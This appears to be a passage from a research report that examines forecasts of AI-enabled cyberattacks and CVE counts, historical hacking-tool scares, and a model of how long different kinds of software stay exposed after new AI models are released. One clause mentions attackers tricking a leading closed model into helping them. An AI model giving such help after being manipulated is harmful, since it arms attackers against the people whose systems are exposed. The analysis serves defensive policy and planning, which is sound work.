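Respondents also estimated the damage that data-destroying worms would do in 2026 if AI reached the threshold. The median expert's figure rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the increase is more informative than the totals. Halstead and Righetti themselves found the starting figures implausible, since they were about ten times what one would expect from past worms.

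### Forecasts of how many flaws would come out

Forecasters also underestimated how many flaws defenders would find. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security teams, predicted that 59,427 flaws would be published that year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). It also called a total of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026).

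*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November. At the year's average pace, the total would reach about 115,000 by the end of December, just inside FIRST's interval. At the pace since July, it would reach about 123,000, just above it.

A spring update did little to improve the forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the expected total to 65,632 and attributed the excess almost entirely to two organizations. It described publications as 46% above forecast, but measured this against 43,757. The new total was only 10% above FIRST's published median, and VulnCheck's count in November was more than 50% above the new total.

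Exploited flaws increased more slowly than published flaws, which more than doubled. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that CISA added 324 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's finding that the exploited share of published flaws is steady at about 1.4%, though this figure may describe only the first half of the year. If that share held all year, the larger total means attackers had begun using about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, compared with 884 in 2025.

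### Forecasts of major attacks

Forecasters have mostly been right about specific disasters because they expected them not to happen. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) covers 31 yes-or-no questions about cybersecurity, 30 of which resolved "no." The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, while someone who always answered "no" would have been right on 30. On the few questions that asked for a number or date, the crowd did about 50% worse than is usual on Metaculus, the tournament's platform.

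Questions about AI attacks followed the same pattern:

- Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs…* (2023) asked about attacks before 2025 in which large language models played a significant part. It ended with a forecast of 0.4% and resolved "no."
- dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…*, asked whether people would generally blame AI hacking for such a disaster by the end of 2024. The final forecast was 0.5%, and the answer was also "no."
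- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The 67 forecasters ended at 4%, and it resolved "no."

These final forecasts deserve only modest credit because they were made when little time remained for an attack. The French refrigeration attacks came about three months after RAND's deadline. They disrupted food supplies and France blamed a state, but even if they had come in time, they would not have counted without evidence that the attackers used AI.

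Newer forecasts are more pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies a roughly 15% overall chance of one by that year. Cyberattacks were among the causes experts mentioned most.

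The same experts forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecasts for 2026 were $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, they were $46 billion and $70 billion. Losses doubled from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion by 2031, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies slower growth. Many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, and patching does little to prevent deception.

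Forecasters underestimated both attackers' and defenders' technical progress. None of these forecasts covered how quickly people would write or install fixes, the steps that have held defenders back most.

### Earlier alarms

People have worried before that a new tool would let anyone hack into computers. In 1995 two researchers released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Newspapers warned of a wave of break-ins that never came, and administrators came to use such scanners routinely.

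In 2003 the programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits. Critics feared it would arm people who couldn't write their own. Criminals did use it, but it also became a standard tool for the testers whom companies hire to break into their networks.

Amateur attacks were a problem from 1998 to 2005. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly launched worms in that period, and some infected tens of millions of systems. These attacks began before Metasploit, and better security later made them much harder. For example, Microsoft moved to monthly patches in 2003 and turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004.

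The alarm was justified in April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya alone caused about $10 billion in damage. Metasploit mostly made known attacks more convenient, whereas the leak gave outsiders a rare and powerful exploit that they could not have built. AI can make known attacks easier and also give people exploits they could not have built, so the mild outcome after Metasploit's release in 2003 is only partly reassuring.

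### Four kinds of software compared

The earlier measurements allow a rough forecast of which software defenders can fix in time. The clock starts when defenders get a new AI model:

exposure = months to find + months to fix + months to install − head start

The table uses a head start of 4 to 7 months. A positive result is how long attackers with an equivalent model can exploit a typical flaw, and a negative result means defenders finish before the head start ends.

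| Software | Find | Fix | Install | Total | Exposure in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically updated browser | 0.5–1.5 | 0–2 | Days, counted as 0 | 0.5–3.5 | −6.5 to −0.5 |
| Self-hosted server product | 1–3 | 0.5–2.5 | 1–4 | 2.5–9.5 | −4.5 to 5.5 |
| Open-source library inside other products | 1–3 | 1–6 | 2–12 | 4–21 | −3 to 17 |
| Unsupported device | — | Never | Replacement after 36–120 | 36–120 | 29 to 116 |

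The ranges are judgments based on a few cases. Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws within a month or two of getting better models. For servers, PHP's 71 days sets the upper end for fixing flaws, and WebLogic's median of 125 days sets the upper end for installing the fixes.

The library's repair time comes from Anthropic's dashboard. Even if every patch counted by November had fixed a flaw reported by late May, about 60% of those early reports would still have been open after more than five months. Once a patch is out, the maker of each product must adopt the new library before owners can install the update. The range of 2 to 12 months for these two steps is the least certain figure in the table.

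GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. At the midpoint of each range, browser makers would finish fixing the flaws it can find and getting the fixes installed by about mid-January 2027, owners of server products by about mid-May, and users of libraries by about the end of November. An equivalent open-weight model, expected between mid-March and mid-June, would arrive early enough to be used against many servers and most products with an outdated library.

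### Changing the head start and the installation time

The next table uses the middle of each range and changes two inputs. It omits the unsupported device because that device's exposure stays above two years in every case.

| Installation | Head start | Browser | Server product | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 7 months | −5 | −1 | 5.5 |
| As estimated | 4 months | −2 | 2 | 8.5 |
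| As estimated | None | 2 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Immediate | 7 months | −5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Immediate | 4 months | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Twice as long | 7 months | −5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Twice as long | 4 months | −2 | 4.5 | 15.5 |

The result for the server product changes sign most easily. With a four-month head start, its owner has to install fixes within about two weeks to finish in time. With a seven-month head start, the owner can take three and a half months. For the library, defenders finish in time only with the seven-month head start and immediate installation, which is unrealistic because two organizations have to act in turn. For the browser, defenders finish late only if they have no head start, for example against attackers who have tricked a leading closed model into helping them.

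Halstead and Righetti's respondents considered a similar policy, in which selected defenders get a model four months before its open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. The table supports that doubt for servers and libraries, but not for browsers.

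### Limits of the comparison

The calculation describes one typical flaw, but defenders don't find all flaws at once. Those they find on the first day get extra time, while others wait in a backlog. In the queueing models, these delays can grow very long. Better AI models also keep adding batches of flaws to the backlog, so a library that needs a year for each batch may never catch up.

Attackers don't always need an equivalent model either. Someone who already holds a zero-day can use it without waiting for disclosure. Once a fix is public, a weaker model may work out the flaw from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A server owner who takes ten weeks to install a patch is therefore exposed for much of that time, even where the table shows a negative number.

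Exposure also does not always lead to damage. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) finds that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total number of published flaws has grown. An unsupported device with nothing valuable behind it may stay exposed for ten years without harm, while attackers could compromise a PaperCut server within hours of starting a campaign.
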